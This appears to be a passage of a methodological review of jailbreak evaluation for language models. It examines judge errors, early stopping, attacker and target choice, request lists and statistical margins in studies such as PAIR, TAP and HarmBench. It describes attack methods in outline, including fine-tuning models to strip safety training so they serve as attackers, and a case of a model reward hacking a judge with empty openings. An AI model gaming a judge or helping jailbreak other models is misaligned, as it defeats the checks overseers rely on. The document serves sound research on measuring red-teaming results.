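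Human judges often agree with each other quite well. Studies usually measure this with statistics that are 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect. Timm and colleagues report 0.80 for two annotators, the JailbreakQR team 0.82 for three, and *JailMeter* (2026) 0.86 for three. These figures show that annotators applied the same rule consistently, but not that the rule was right.

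Agreement is also lowest on answers where the judge's own votes are split, which is where it matters most. For *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026), one annotator labelled 618 answers without seeing the verdicts of the automated judge, which had voted five times on each. The annotator agreed with the judge on 79% of the 80 answers with a unanimous vote, but on only 56% of the 341 with a split vote, little better than a coin toss. The annotator labelled 494 answers as jailbreaks, compared with the judge's 402, so the judge understated success on this sample. With only one annotator, it is impossible to tell how many of these disagreements a second person would have settled in the judge's favour.

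Much of the disagreement comes from the definition of success. Suppose a target gives half of the requested steps. JailMeter's rule requires a complete, clear and relevant answer, so its annotators should reject this one. The JailbreakQR annotators could call it a partial success, which counts as a jailbreak in Mu's comparison. A judge that accepts the answer would then be wrong on JailMeter but right on JailbreakQR.

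Chouldechova and colleagues argue that a judge's accuracy has no clear meaning until a study defines a successful jailbreak. They urge caution about published accuracy figures, including those they cite. The definition matters most for subjects such as hate speech and stereotyping, where people disagree about what is harmful.

Timm and colleagues defined a jailbreak as an answer that gives specific, usable guidance towards the original goal. For technical requests, the answer also had to be detailed and consistent enough for an expert to assess its accuracy. The annotators were experienced at attacking models but were not experts in weapons or biology, so their labels do not establish that the guidance was correct. The StrongREJECT rubric has a similar limit, since an answer can be specific and convincing but false.

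## What happens when the judge steers and stops the search

The error rates in the previous section come from judges grading fixed sets of answers. During a search, the judge's verdicts can influence which answers the target produces next, and they determine when the search ends.

### Three jobs for one judge

A judge can do up to three jobs in a search. It can give feedback that the attacker model reads before writing the next prompt, signal when to stop, and supply the final verdict used to calculate the attack success rate (ASR).

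In the 2024 version of PAIR, the classifier Llama Guard did all three, but its feedback contained almost no information. Llama Guard outputs only yes or no, and a yes ends the search, so every score the attacker model received was a zero. The attacker's only other feedback came from the target's answers. GPT-4, the judge in the original 2023 version, scored answers from 1 to 10, which can show that one failed prompt came closer than another. The judge has more influence in TAP, where it also deletes off-topic prompts and its scores determine which branches the search keeps.

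Early stopping makes a false positive a more serious error than a missed jailbreak. If the judge mistakes a harmless answer for a jailbreak, the search ends, and nobody learns whether a later prompt would have worked. After a missed jailbreak, the search continues and may find another one that the judge recognises, using some extra target calls.

A second judge can rescore the accepted answers, but it can't undo the first judge's decisions about when to stop. Suppose that 1% of the answers to every request are real jailbreaks, and that the judge recognises 90% of these and wrongly accepts 1% of harmless answers. It then accepts about 1.9% of all answers, and slightly fewer than half of those are real jailbreaks. With up to 90 independent answers per request, the rates are:

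| What is counted | Share of requests |
|---|---|
| The judge in the search accepts an answer | 82% |
| A perfect second judge confirms the accepted answer | 39% |
| At least one of 90 answers would be a real jailbreak | 60% |

The first rate is too high because it includes false positives, and the second is too low because those false positives ended some searches that would have found a real jailbreak later. The second judge could measure the 60% only by reading all 90 answers from a search without early stopping.

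Using one model in several roles doesn't always inflate the result. In one experiment in *AgentRedBench* (2026), a test of AI agents that work with business software, Anthropic's Haiku filled every role, including attacker and judge. GPT-5.4 then rescored 178 stored attempts. It confirmed 60 of Haiku's 65 successes, downgraded three to partial successes and rejected two. It also found at least partial success in 11 of the 86 attempts that Haiku had labelled failures. The total number of full and partial successes rose from 92 to 100. The rescoring could find missed successes because it included failures, which many such checks leave out.

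### False positives accumulate

If the judge wrongly accepts a share f of harmless answers, and its mistakes are independent, the chance of at least one false positive in B harmless answers is

1 − (1 − f)^B.

The formula for repeated attempts in the section on query budgets applies to the judge's mistakes as well as the target's. PAIR allows up to 90 answers per request and TAP up to 340.

| FPR per answer | 10 answers | 90 answers | 340 answers |
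|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 8.6% | 28.8% |
| 1% | 9.6% | 59.5% | 96.7% |
| 7% | 51.6% | 99.9% | almost 100% |

If the judge has a false positive rate of 1%, a target that never complies would still appear jailbroken on 59.5% of requests after 90 answers to each. Keeping that figure below 5% would require a false positive rate of about 0.06%, or one mistake in roughly 1,750 harmless answers. To show with 95% confidence that a judge is that accurate, a team would need to test it on about 5,300 harmless answers and find no mistakes. Most validation sets contain no more than a few hundred answers.

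*ATTCK-R* (2026) underestimates this effect. Its attack holds conversations of up to eight turns, with retries, and uses the same judge for feedback and the final verdict. The team estimated that the judge wrongly reports a severe violation about 5% of the time, and concluded that roughly 95% of the reported successes were genuine. This applies the 5% error rate once per conversation, but the judge scores every turn, and the attack stops at the first severe verdict. If errors are independent across turns, the chance of at least one false severe verdict in eight turns is 34%, and retries would raise it further.

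The team also corrected its average ASR of 70.6% with the formula for single answers, and reported a true rate of about 70%. With the error rates given in the paper, the formula gives 80%. The formula is also the wrong one to use here, because it assumes one verdict per request. The error rates don't match the ASR either, because they cover violations of any severity and the ASR counts only severe ones.

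### Errors depend on the kind of answer

The independence assumption fails badly for at least one target. PAIR had a 0% attack success rate against Claude-2, so Llama Guard judged as many as 9,000 answers (90 for each of 100 requests) and accepted none. At the 7% false positive rate that Chao and colleagues measured on their calibration set, it would have wrongly accepted about 630 of 9,000 answers. Even a rate of 0.1% would have produced about nine false positives.

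This is probably because Claude-2 mostly gave clear refusals, which Llama Guard almost never misread. The 7% is an average over the mix of harmless answers in the calibration set, and presumably comes mostly from ambiguous ones. False positives are therefore unlikely for a well-defended target that refuses plainly, but more likely for one that deflects, writes fiction or answers a milder question, even if it never provides anything harmful.

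PAIR's 88% ASR on Vicuna also shows that the calibration rates don't carry over to a search. As the previous section noted, the single-answer correction turns 88% into an impossible 176%. If the search is instead treated as 90 independent answers, an 88% ASR would mean that the judge accepted about 2.3% of them. That is below the 7% it should have accepted by mistake alone, so the corrected share of real jailbreaks would be negative.

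If the judge tends to misread answers to the same requests, false positives accumulate more slowly than the formula predicts. At the extreme, it might misread every answer to 1% of requests and no answers to the rest. The overall FPR would still be 1%, but the share of requests with a false positive would stay at 1% after 90 answers instead of reaching 59.5%. Real searches probably fall between these two figures. Rewriting the prompt each time likely produces more varied answers than repeating it, which would bring the share closer to 59.5%.

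Whether a judge misses a jailbreak also depends on the form of the answer. In *Know Thy Judge* (2025), minor changes that left an answer equally harmful raised one judge's false negative rate by as much as 24 percentage points. Such misses could keep a search going past its first real success.

### Optimising against the judge

A judge's mistakes can also become more common during a search if its feedback rewards them. In an extreme example from outside safety testing, *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a training run in which a language model earned a reward whenever a judge accepted its answer to a reasoning problem. The model ended up writing only empty openings such as "Thought process:", and the judge kept accepting them. In later tests, similar phrases and single punctuation marks fooled a range of judges, with false positive rates of up to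 about 80%.

Jailbreak searches put less pressure on the judge. The attacker model in PAIR or TAP isn't retrained between prompts, and it can influence the judged answer only indirectly, because the target writes it. But TAP keeps the ten highest-scoring leaves out of as many as 40, which favours leaves the judge has overrated as well as those that are really promising.

The human labels that Mehrotra and colleagues collected fit this concern. Human labelling lowered the sum of PAIR's success rates over the nine targets in the previous section's table by 9%, and the sum of TAP's by 15%. GPT-4 judged both methods, but only TAP used its scores to decide which branches to keep. This is weak evidence, since TAP could also make more target calls, which gave the judge more chances to make a mistake.

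A clean test would rerun the same attack with a different judge giving the feedback, and have one independent judge score all the results. *ATTCK-R* suggests such a judge swap but leaves it for future work. It also acknowledges that one wrong verdict mid-conversation can change everything that follows.

The highest success rates come from a search that runs until its own judge rates an attack as successful. *REPRO* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) describes an attack that keeps a population of prompts and combines and rewrites the more successful ones. It reached a 100% ASR on all 36 targets tested. The judge, a small model called Qwen3-8B, scored the answers, stopped the search and gave the final verdict. Half of the searches with query records ended within 24 target calls, but the longest used 5,589.

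Alotaibi and Ahmed acknowledge that judge errors accumulate in the reported rate, and that a score of 100% leaves no room for false positives. They rescored the accepted answers with the JailbreakBench and HarmBench judge instructions, and the rate stayed at 100%, but they did not use the judge models that those benchmarks specify. They also explain that rescoring answers the first judge selected can't put a limit on that judge's share of false positives.

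Their main defence is that Qwen3-8B is a strict judge. They had GPT-4 and a Mistral model rescore 365 answers from five targets, and report that GPT-4 was more lenient than Qwen3-8B in 54 of the 60 cases where the two disagreed. But the published table shows the opposite, with GPT-4 rejecting 54 of the 237 answers that Qwen3-8B accepted and accepting only six that Qwen3-8B rejected.

The table is probably right and the text wrong. The table's three pairwise comparisons imply the same totals, with Qwen3-8B accepting 237 answers, Mistral 223 and GPT-4 189. If the columns were reversed, the totals would contradict each other. By the table's figures, GPT-4 rejected 23% of the answers that Qwen3-8B accepted. If the same share applied to all of REPRO's successes, GPT-4 would confirm about 77% of them. That is still a high rate, and some of the rejected searches might have succeeded if they had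 continued.

### An audit of 6,642 flagged answers

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) is the largest study of how judges perform on the output of attacks. The team drew 100 requests at random from HarmBench and used four open-weight targets: two Gemma 3 models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 32B. There were five attacks:

- sending the plain request many times;
- the character-string attack by Zou and colleagues;
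- GCG-REINFORCE, a version of that attack that also optimises for a judge's score;
- Best-of-N;
- PAIR.

A trained version of the StrongREJECT judge scored every answer from 0 to 1, and people labelled only answers that scored above 0.5. The team labelled 2,370 answers, and paid annotators who had passed a short quiz labelled another 4,272. They rated each answer from 1, a clear refusal, to 5, full compliance. An answer rated 3 or more counted as harmful, even if it complied only partially or its information was wrong. The team checked 90 of the paid annotators' labels and agreed with 95% of them.

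The team then tested four other judges on 2,746 of these answers, chosen so that half the answers for each combination of attack and target were harmful. The judges' average accuracy was only slightly higher than the 50% expected from guessing, and it varied with the attack and the target. On answers to plain requests, HarmBench's classifier was right 45% of the time for Llama 3.1 8B and 58% for the larger Gemma model.

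Changing the threshold for a positive verdict didn't solve the problem. For each attack on Llama 3.1 8B, the team calculated how often the judge JailJudge scored a random harmful answer above a random harmless one. The results ranged from 48% to 64%, and guessing would again give 50%. The lowest result was for GCG-REINFORCE, the attack that optimises directly for a judge's score. Averaging several judges' scores didn't help much either.

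These errors could change the ranking of attacks. In one comparison, Best-of-N had the highest ASR, but the lowest after the team multiplied each attack's ASR by the judge's precision. Human ratings of how harmful the answers were stayed roughly flat as an attack progressed, and neither the judges' scores nor their accuracy improved steadily.

The "coin flip" in the title describes only difficult cases. StrongREJECT had already removed most of the plain refusals, which are easy to judge. A judge that is right about all of 800 plain refusals but only half of 200 ambiguous answers would still be 90% accurate overall. HarmBench's classifier shows a similar contrast. Its published precision and TPR imply an accuracy of about 90% on the 596 answers that Gao used, although that test favours the classifier. The difficult cases still matter a great deal, because a search usually ends on an answer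 that at least looks like compliance.

The same filter limits the finding about how harm changes during an attack. The ratings cover only answers that StrongREJECT had flagged, so they don't measure whether later prompts made such answers more common. An attack could turn many refusals into compliance while the average harm among flagged answers stayed the same. The team acknowledges in an appendix that the filter probably explains why the ratings were already high at the start.

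Multiplying the ASR by precision can also understate a search's true success rate, because it treats each request as though it had one accepted answer. A request with several accepted answers is more likely to include a real jailbreak, and stopping at a false positive can hide a later success. In the example at the start of this section, the correction gives 39% when the true rate is 60%. This may explain some of Best-of-N's fall in the ranking.

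The audit classifies PAIR inconsistently. It describes PAIR as refining prompts with feedback from a safety judge, then lists it among the attacks that work without such feedback. PAIR is therefore not a clean baseline for measuring the effect of optimising against a judge.

The published figures also contain errors. The paper gives the harmful answers as "1437, 78%" and the harmless ones as "5205, 22%", but 1,437 is 22% of 6,642. The counts are probably correct and the percentages swapped. The paper also reports that the number of answers fell with each step from rating 1 to rating 5, in which case ratings 3 to 5 could make up at most 60%. The total number of labels appears once as 6,442 instead of 6,642, and the average accuracy over all 100 requests is 57% in one place and 53% in another. The ICML 2026 listing for *A Coin Flip for Safety* repeats the original abstract, including the 6,642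 labels and the conclusion.

If only 22% of the flagged answers were harmful, StrongREJECT wrongly flagged the other 78%. These percentages depend on how many answers came from each attack, so they don't measure the judge's precision in general. But Beyer and colleagues also used StrongREJECT and two of the same targets, so their repeated-sampling success rates after 50 or 1,000 tries may include many false positives.

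### What better checks cost

A held-out judge, which plays no part in the search, is the remedy that adds the least computation. If it rescores only the accepted answers, it needs at most one call per request. But the result depends on which judge a team chooses. In *ShallowDefend* (2026), verdicts from different judges on the same answers were only moderately correlated, even when the judges were of the same type.

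A held-out judge can also make the same mistakes as the first judge. *A Coin Flip for Safety* measured how often each of its four judges was right on answers that the other three had all misjudged. Three of the four were right on just over half of all answers, but on only 17% to 30% of those the others had misjudged. Agreement between judges is therefore weak evidence that they are right. Zhao and colleagues similarly found that a majority vote over several verdicts did not reliably prevent false positives.

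Another option is to end the search only when two judges both accept an answer. If each had an independent FPR of 1%, the chance that both would wrongly accept the same answer at least once in 90 answers would be 0.9%, compared with 59.5% for a single judge. Shared blind spots would raise the 0.9% figure, and the search would need more target calls because it would continue past answers that only one judge accepted. Both judges would influence the search, so an independent final verdict would require a third judge.

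Human checks can catch mistakes that automated judges share. Checking every success by hand is manageable, since a list of 100 requests produces at most 100 accepted answers per attack and target. Alotaibi and Ahmed say the most valuable addition to their own study would be a held-out judge and human labels for a sample of successes.

Checking failures takes far more work than checking successes. For PAIR's attack on Claude-2, it would mean reading up to 9,000 answers. A random sample of 200 would be practical, but finding no jailbreaks in it would only show, with 95% confidence, that fewer than about 1.5% of the answers were real jailbreaks. If 1.5% were, and they were spread evenly and independently, 74% of requests would have at least one. If people check only the successes, their corrections can only lower the ASR.

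The third remedy is to collect several accepted answers per request before stopping, as *A Coin Flip for Safety* recommends. In the example at the start of this section, a single accepted answer has a 48% chance of being a real jailbreak, and five have a 96% chance of including at least one. But each accepted answer takes about 53 target calls on average, so five would take about 265, almost three times PAIR's limit. Resending a successful prompt would take fewer calls, but it would add little for targets at temperature 0, the setting Chao and colleagues used.

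Collecting several accepted answers helps less if the judge makes the same mistake each time. A target might respond to every version of a request with a harmless story that the judge misreads, and five accepted stories would then be no stronger evidence than one. A person who read all five would notice the mistake, but labelling all five takes five times as much work.

Turning off early stopping would let other judges or people rescore the complete record later, but it would require more calls to the target. For PAIR's attack on Vicuna, the published averages imply about 1,960 target calls over 100 requests. The same attack would need 9,000 without early stopping.

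## How the choice of models and requests changes the rate

Even with a perfect judge and a fixed number of target calls, an attack success rate (ASR) would depend on the attacker model, the target model and the requests tested.

### Attackers that refuse or break the format

Chao and colleagues ran PAIR against Vicuna with three different attacker models, using the same 100 requests and the same limit of 90 target calls.

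| Attacker model | Parameters | ASR | Target calls per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral | 56 billion | 88% | 10.0 |
| Vicuna | 13 billion | 78% | 20.0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 175 billion | 69% | 28.6 |

The largest model was the worst attacker. All three runs used the same target, so the target's robustness can't explain the 19-point gap between Mixtral and GPT-3.5. Chance is also an unlikely explanation, because the gap is more than three standard errors. Vicuna's result is less clearly different from the other two.

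Chao and colleagues suggest two reasons why GPT-3.5 did worse than Mixtral and Vicuna as the attacker model. First, GPT-3.5 had safety training that the other two lacked, which would make it worse at helping to write jailbreaks. Second, PAIR's attacker must return its assessment and new prompt in a fixed, machine-readable format. The team could keep the open models in this format by writing the first characters of each reply for them, but couldn't do this with GPT-3.5. GPT-3.5 also tended to invent an assessment on the first turn, when there was no earlier prompt to assess. The paper doesn't count refusals or formatting errors, so both reasons remain hypotheses.

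The ASR can drop considerably when the attacker model wastes turns on refusals or formatting errors. Suppose that each usable prompt has an independent 3% chance of success and that the attacker model gets 90 turns. If every turn produces a usable prompt, the attack succeeds on 94% of requests. If only half do, it succeeds on 75%. Against a more robust target, where each usable prompt has a 0.3% chance, losing half the turns cuts the rate from 24% to 13%. A low ASR can therefore mean that the attacker model produced too few usable prompts. Studies could show how often this happens by reporting the share of attacker calls that produced a usable prompt.

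The attacker model can also differ between rows of the same results table. *AB jailbreaking* describes a hybrid attack in which a language model writes prompt variants and an optimiser then adds a string of characters. Its attack success rate averaged 93% over four request lists and reached 99% on one of them. The paper attributes the 99% to the larger commercial attacker model the team used for that list, Gemini 2.5 Flash, so the figure doesn't show that those requests were easier.

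### Attackers of different ability

*Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues, 2025) compares models after removing attacker refusals as far as possible. The researchers fine-tuned 22 open models on about 1,500 harmful examples to undo their safety training, then tested more than 600 pairings of these attackers with 29 targets. For each pair, they ran up to four attacks (PAIR, TAP, Crescendo and the persuasion attack PAP) on the first 50 HarmBench requests. Each attacker acted as the judge within its own search. HarmBench's classifier, which had no influence on the search, then scored all the answers. A request counted as a success if any of up to 25 attempts worked.

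The team measured general ability with MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects. An attacker's average ASR rose almost linearly with its MMLU-Pro score. The paper reports the rank correlation as above 0.88 in one place and above 0.84 in another, both high.

For each target, Panfilov and colleagues took the highest ASR that each attacker achieved with any of the four attacks, and fitted the curve

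logit(ASR) = k · [logit(a) − logit(t)] + b,

where a and t are the MMLU-Pro scores of the attacker and the target, and logit(x) = ln(x/(1 − x)). The median fit has k = 1.73 and b = −0.79. It implies the following rates:

| Attacker's score | Target's score | Predicted ASR |
|---|---|---|
| 62% | 40% | 68% |
| 62% | 62% | 31% |
| 40% | 62% | 9% |

In the last two rows, which describe the same target, replacing a weak attacker with one as capable as the target more than triples the predicted ASR. The strongest attacker in the study scored about 62%, and the closed commercial targets all scored higher. The low rates against those targets were therefore measured with attackers weaker than the targets, and a stronger attacker might have done better.

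The curve is a less reliable guide to what makes a target robust. More capable models are often newer, and their developers may also have given them better safety training, so the effects of capability and safety training are hard to separate. Four early Llama models resisted attacks far better than their scores predicted, and Panfilov and colleagues left them out of the median fit. They suspect that the Llama 2 models refuse too readily in general and that Llama 3 8B was trained against attacks.

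In an earlier study, Mazeika and colleagues found no relation between size and robustness within model families. PAIR succeeded on 50.2% of requests against the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen, 46.0% against the 14-billion version and 46.3% against the 72-billion version. The two findings may be compatible, because in the later study the ASR fell steeply only once the target was more capable than the attacker.

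Special training can also make a small model a strong attacker. The survey *Jailbreaking and Mitigation of Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2024) describes attackers with 1 billion parameters that learned to jailbreak much larger models through reinforcement learning. MMLU-Pro scores probably wouldn't reflect this skill. Panfilov and colleagues acknowledge this limit, but add that attackers trained against one target often do poorly against newer ones.

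In an experiment by Panfilov and colleagues, the attacker mattered more than the judge. They ran PAIR with two fixed attackers and changed only the judge that guided the search. The share of requests with at least one success in 25 attempts hardly changed. A better judge helped only when the search had to pick a single best prompt. However, both attackers were small models, and the final classifier scored every answer, so an early mistake by the guiding judge couldn't keep a later success from being counted.

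The choice of attacker can also distort comparisons between attack methods. Crescendo did worse overall than PAIR and TAP when all three had the same query budget. Panfilov and colleagues attribute its original success to the use of GPT-4 as the attacker.

### Reasoning models as attackers

Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver (2026), in *Large reasoning models are autonomous jailbreak agents*, report an ASR of 97.14%, but this figure combines many attackers and targets. They used four reasoning models, which work through a problem in hidden text before they answer, to attack nine targets with 70 requests in ten-turn conversations. Three judge models scored every answer from 0 to 5, and only a 5, for detailed instructions that a layperson could follow, counted as a jailbreak. The three researchers also scored 100 answers, and their average scores agreed closely with the judges'.

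The 97.14% means that 68 of the 70 requests succeeded for at least one pairing of attacker and target. Each request had 4 × 9 × 10 = 360 chances to succeed. The rates for individual attackers, which apparently count a success against any of the nine targets, were 90% for DeepSeek-R1, 87% for Grok 3 Mini, 71% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 13% for Qwen3 235B.

All four attackers faced the same targets, so Qwen3 failed mostly because of its own behavior. It often revealed its strategy to the target, and sometimes confused its role and tried to prevent the jailbreak. DeepSeek-R1 sometimes refused to continue, but usually after it had already succeeded. The attackers didn't appear able to succeed when they received only a brief order to jailbreak the target, without guidance on how to do it.

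Hagendorff and colleagues found that DeepSeek-V3, which does not reason, was a weaker attacker than three reasoning models, but their experiment does not show that reasoning caused the difference. They conclude that reasoning is essential for high success rates, because DeepSeek-V3 got the top score on only four of 900 answers. Those 900 answers correspond to ten requests, so the four could mean success on anywhere from one to four requests. DeepSeek-V3's average harm score was 0.89, below DeepSeek-R1's 1.84 but above the 0.55 of Qwen3 235B, which does reason.

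### Which targets go into the average

In the same study, success rates for individual targets ranged from 3% for Claude 4 Sonnet to 90% for DeepSeek-V3. A headline rate that counts success against any target mostly reflects the weakest targets. An average is less extreme but still depends on how many weakly trained models the researchers include.

HarmBench (Mazeika et al., 2024) tested PAIR and TAP on 29 text models, and its results show how much the choice of models affects the success rate. The table regroups the published rates, separating the three Llama 2 and three Claude models from the rest.

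| Targets | PAIR: average ASR | TAP: average ASR |
|---|---|---|
| All 29 | 41% | 45% |
| Llama 2 and Claude (6) | 9% | 8% |
| The other 23 | 49% | 55% |

PAIR's ASR would have been about 9% if only the six strongly trained models had been tested, and 49% if they had been left out. The choice of models can also affect how attacks rank. TAP leads over all 29 targets, but PAIR did at least as well on each of the six. TAP's overall lead therefore comes from the other 23, though the differences on the six are too small to show that PAIR is better against robust models.

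Vicuna is a common target because it is free and easy to run. Its developers made it by fine-tuning a Llama model on conversations with commercial chatbots, and it has few safeguards of its own. A 90% success rate against Vicuna may therefore be weak evidence that an attack is strong. Also, when one attack already succeeds on nearly every request, a better one cannot score much higher.

### Versions, settings and filters

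A model's name doesn't fully identify the target, because releases with the same name can give different rates. HarmBench tested the June and November 2023 releases of GPT-3.5 Turbo. Between them, PAIR's ASR fell from 46.8% to 35.0%, and the ASR of a set of hand-written jailbreak templates fell from 24.5% to 2.8%. But the rate for undisguised requests rose from 21.3% to 33.0%. Mazeika and colleagues left out the March 2023 versions because OpenAI didn't guarantee access to them after June 2024, which would have made the results impossible to reproduce.

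Target models usually receive a system prompt. Chao and colleagues used each model's default where one was available. Llama 2's default included instructions to avoid harmful, unethical and illegal content, whereas Vicuna's called only for helpful, detailed and polite answers. This difference may explain part of the gap between PAIR's success rates of 88% against Vicuna and 4% against Llama 2. Panfilov and colleagues removed the difference by giving every target the Llama 2 prompt. Hagendorff and colleagues gave every target the same short instruction to be a helpful assistant, with no mention of safety.

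An added instruction can have a large effect on the success rate. In a test with ten requests, Hagendorff and colleagues added a fixed instruction to every message, telling the target to refuse if the conversation had asked for or built up to something harmful. DeepSeek-R1 then got the top harm score on only five of 900 answers. They didn't measure whether the instruction also made the targets refuse harmless questions.

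The target models in PAIR, HarmBench and the study by Hagendorff and colleagues all ran at temperature 0. This setting makes the results easier to reproduce, but the results don't show whether a service running the same model at a higher temperature would comply if someone sent the same prompt repeatedly.

The limit on answer length can also change the rate. Chao and colleagues cut off PAIR's targets at 150 tokens, roughly 110 English words. Mehrotra and colleagues kept the number of tokens per query similar across methods where they could. This makes their comparison of TAP with PAIR fairer, but neither rate is comparable with one from a study that allows longer answers. HarmBench lets targets write up to 512 tokens. Its designers found that the length limit alone could change the ASR by up to 30% when the judge looked for refusal phrases, and that longer answers lowered the rate.

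Chouldechova and colleagues argue that this effect comes mainly from the judge. Extra sentences at the end of a harmful answer don't usually make it harmless, but they may contain words such as "illegal" or "unethical", which the judge counts as signs of refusal even in a closing warning. A judge that requires detailed instructions could have the opposite problem, since a limit of 150 tokens may cut off an answer before the details appear. In that case the shorter answer really is less harmful, so the limit changes the target's output as well as how the judge scores it.

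Commercial services may also run filters, separate from the model, that block prompts or answers. Mazeika and colleagues couldn't switch off the filters on Claude and Gemini, while to their knowledge OpenAI's API had none. HarmBench therefore measured PAIR's 2.8% success rate against Claude 2.1 with filters and its 33.0% against GPT-4 Turbo without them, so the difference doesn't show which company had trained its model better. In the TAP paper, adding Llama Guard as a filter for GPT-4 Turbo cut PAIR's success rate from 44% to 22% without any change to the model.

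Whether to include filters depends on what the test is for. Deciding whether a service is safe to offer requires testing it with the filters that users will face, while studying safety training requires removing the filters, or at least comparing models with the same ones.

### Requests that break no policy

The list of requests may contain questions that a model has no reason to refuse. Chouldechova and colleagues examined the 160 requests from the study by Chu and colleagues, which are meant to cover 16 kinds of content that large providers prohibit, with ten requests for each. One of the adult-content requests asks for tips on using dating apps. Sent once and without any disguise, the 160 requests succeeded 31% to 52% of the time, depending on the target. The rate reached 80% to 94% in some categories, including adult content.

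They then compared the ten requests on political activities with OpenAI's usage policy, which prohibited campaigning and lobbying, including campaign material aimed at particular groups. Answering would clearly break the policy for only one request; seven were borderline, and two clearly broke no rule. Many of the requests only asked whether the model *could* help with a prohibited activity. Chu and colleagues had reported success rates above 80% in this category on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and presented this as a failure to enforce the policy. But a target could answer nine of these ten requests, a 90% success rate, without clearly breaking the policy.

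The count covers one small category and depends on one team's reading of the policy. Other readers might classify the seven borderline requests differently. The count also doesn't apply to AdvBench, HarmBench or JailbreakBench, which use different requests. But this kind of check takes little work, and a high success rate for undisguised requests is a reason to read the list of requests before concluding that the target is unsafe.

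Requests also differ in difficulty, which makes comparisons between subjects unreliable. Hagendorff and colleagues found that 7.9% of answers about cybercrime got the top harm score, compared with 2.3% of answers about drugs. The target models may have stronger safeguards against drug requests, or the cybercrime requests may have been easier. Chouldechova and colleagues compare this to giving students a beginner's test in one subject and a graduate test in another.

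The type of request can matter more than the choice of attack. The 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model gave way more often on HarmBench's contextual requests, which supply background material, than on its standard ones:

| Requests | PAIR | TAP |
|---|---|---|
| Standard (200) | 7.5% | 5.5% |
| Contextual (100) | 19.0% | 25.0% |
| All text requests, including copyright | 9.3% | 9.3% |

TAP's rate was more than four times as high on the contextual requests as on the standard ones. The two attacks tied overall, but PAIR did slightly better on the standard requests and TAP on the contextual ones. The same pattern appears with the 13-billion-parameter version, but the differences are only a few requests. Copyright requests lower the overall rate, partly because HarmBench counts an attack on them as successful only if the answer reproduces the protected text.

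### Duplicates and public test sets

A long list of requests can provide less information than its length suggests, because many may be versions of the same request. Mazeika and colleagues counted only 58 distinct behaviours among AdvBench's 520 instructions, so each behaviour appears about nine times on average. A target model that refuses one version will probably refuse many of the others.

Survey statisticians allow for such clusters with an effective sample size,

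n_eff = n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ],

where n is the number of requests, m is the number of versions of each behaviour and ρ is the correlation between results for different versions. With m = 9 and ρ = 0.5, the 520 instructions are worth about 104 independent ones. If all versions always gave the same result, they would be worth only 58. Duplicates also give extra weight to whatever the list repeats most. Rephrased requests are still useful for testing whether a target's refusals depend on wording, but a study should group them before it calculates an error margin.

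A developer may also have trained a model on the requests in a public list, either deliberately or because they were in text collected from the web. HarmBench has a rule against tuning on its test requests, but compliance is voluntary. A model that has learned to refuse those exact requests would get a lower ASR, even if it still complied with similar ones.

Training against part of a test can produce a misleading improvement. Mazeika and colleagues trained a version of the open model Zephyr to resist the character-string attack of Zou and colleagues. That attack's ASR dropped from 69.5% to 5.5%, but PAIR's fell only from 58.8% to 48.0%, and TAP's from 66.5% to 60.8%. The experiment involved training against an attack rather than memorising requests, but it shows that a low rate on one familiar test may be a poor guide to the rates on others.

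Testing on new or private requests reduces the risk that results depend on a well-known list. Mehrotra and colleagues also ran TAP on a new list and again found high success rates, which makes it less likely that the method worked only on AdvBench. Hagendorff and colleagues wrote their own list because they found AdvBench repetitive and some of its requests nonsensical, and they share it only with researchers who ask. Restricting access makes it harder for developers to train on the requests, but also harder for outsiders to check them. Another weakness is that Grok 3 generated the requests and was also one of the nine targets and one of the three judges.

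### How much of a difference is chance

A list of requests is a sample, and another sample would give a somewhat different ASR. If the requests are independent and the true rate is p, about 95% of samples give a rate within

1.96 · √[p(1 − p)/n]

of it. The margin, in percentage points either way, is:

| Requests | At a rate of 50% | At a rate of 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 14 | 8 |
| 100 | 10 | 6 |
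| 200 | 7 | 4 |
| 400 | 5 | 3 |

Halving the margin of error takes four times as many requests. More attempts per request don't reduce it, because they raise the rate being measured without adding to the sample. The formula also fails near 0% and 100%, where it gives a margin close to zero. The Wilson interval is a standard alternative that works in these cases. For PAIR's 0 successes in 100 requests against Claude 2, the Wilson interval runs from 0% to 3.7%.

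The preprint by Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver (2025) gives 95% confidence intervals for seven of its nine targets, and these match the intervals the Wilson formula gives for 70 requests. Each rate apparently counts a success by any of the four attackers.

| Target | Successes out of 70 | ASR | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 2 | 3% | 1–10% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 23 | 33% | 23–45% |
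| o4-mini | 24 | 34% | 24–46% |
| GPT-4o | 43 | 61% | 50–72% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50 | 71% | 60–81% |
| Qwen3 30B | 50 | 71% | 60–81% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 63 | 90% | 81–95% |

Claude 4 Sonnet is clearly the most resistant target, and DeepSeek-V3 is clearly the least. Llama 3.1 and o4-mini differ by one request, which is too little to rank them. GPT-4o was less resistant than both, and its ten-point advantage over Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3 could easily be chance. The two-request difference between the top two attackers, DeepSeek-R1 and Grok 3 Mini, could also easily be chance.

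A difference can be clear even when the intervals overlap, because all the models faced the same requests. Suppose attack A succeeds on 60 of 100 requests and attack B on 50. If A succeeded on every request where B did, plus ten more, a split this one-sided would occur by chance only about 0.2% of the time. If A alone succeeded on 30 requests and B alone on 20, a difference at least this large would occur by chance about 20% of the time. The ASRs are the same in both cases, so readers need per-request results to tell the cases apart.

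Picking the best of several results biases the rate upward. Panfilov and colleagues describe each target's vulnerability by the highest ASR that any combination of attacker and attack achieved on 50 requests. If ten attackers all had a true rate of 50% and their errors were independent, the highest of the ten measured rates would average about 61%. The actual bias is probably smaller because the attackers shared the same requests. Rerunning the best combination on new requests would remove this bias.

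All these margins assume that the requests were drawn at random from a larger population. But Panfilov and colleagues used the first 50 requests on HarmBench's list, and Hagendorff and colleagues used 70 that a language model wrote and people checked. The margins therefore leave out the uncertainty about whether someone with a different idea of what counts as harmful would have written a harder or easier list.

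## How results for the same attack compare across studies

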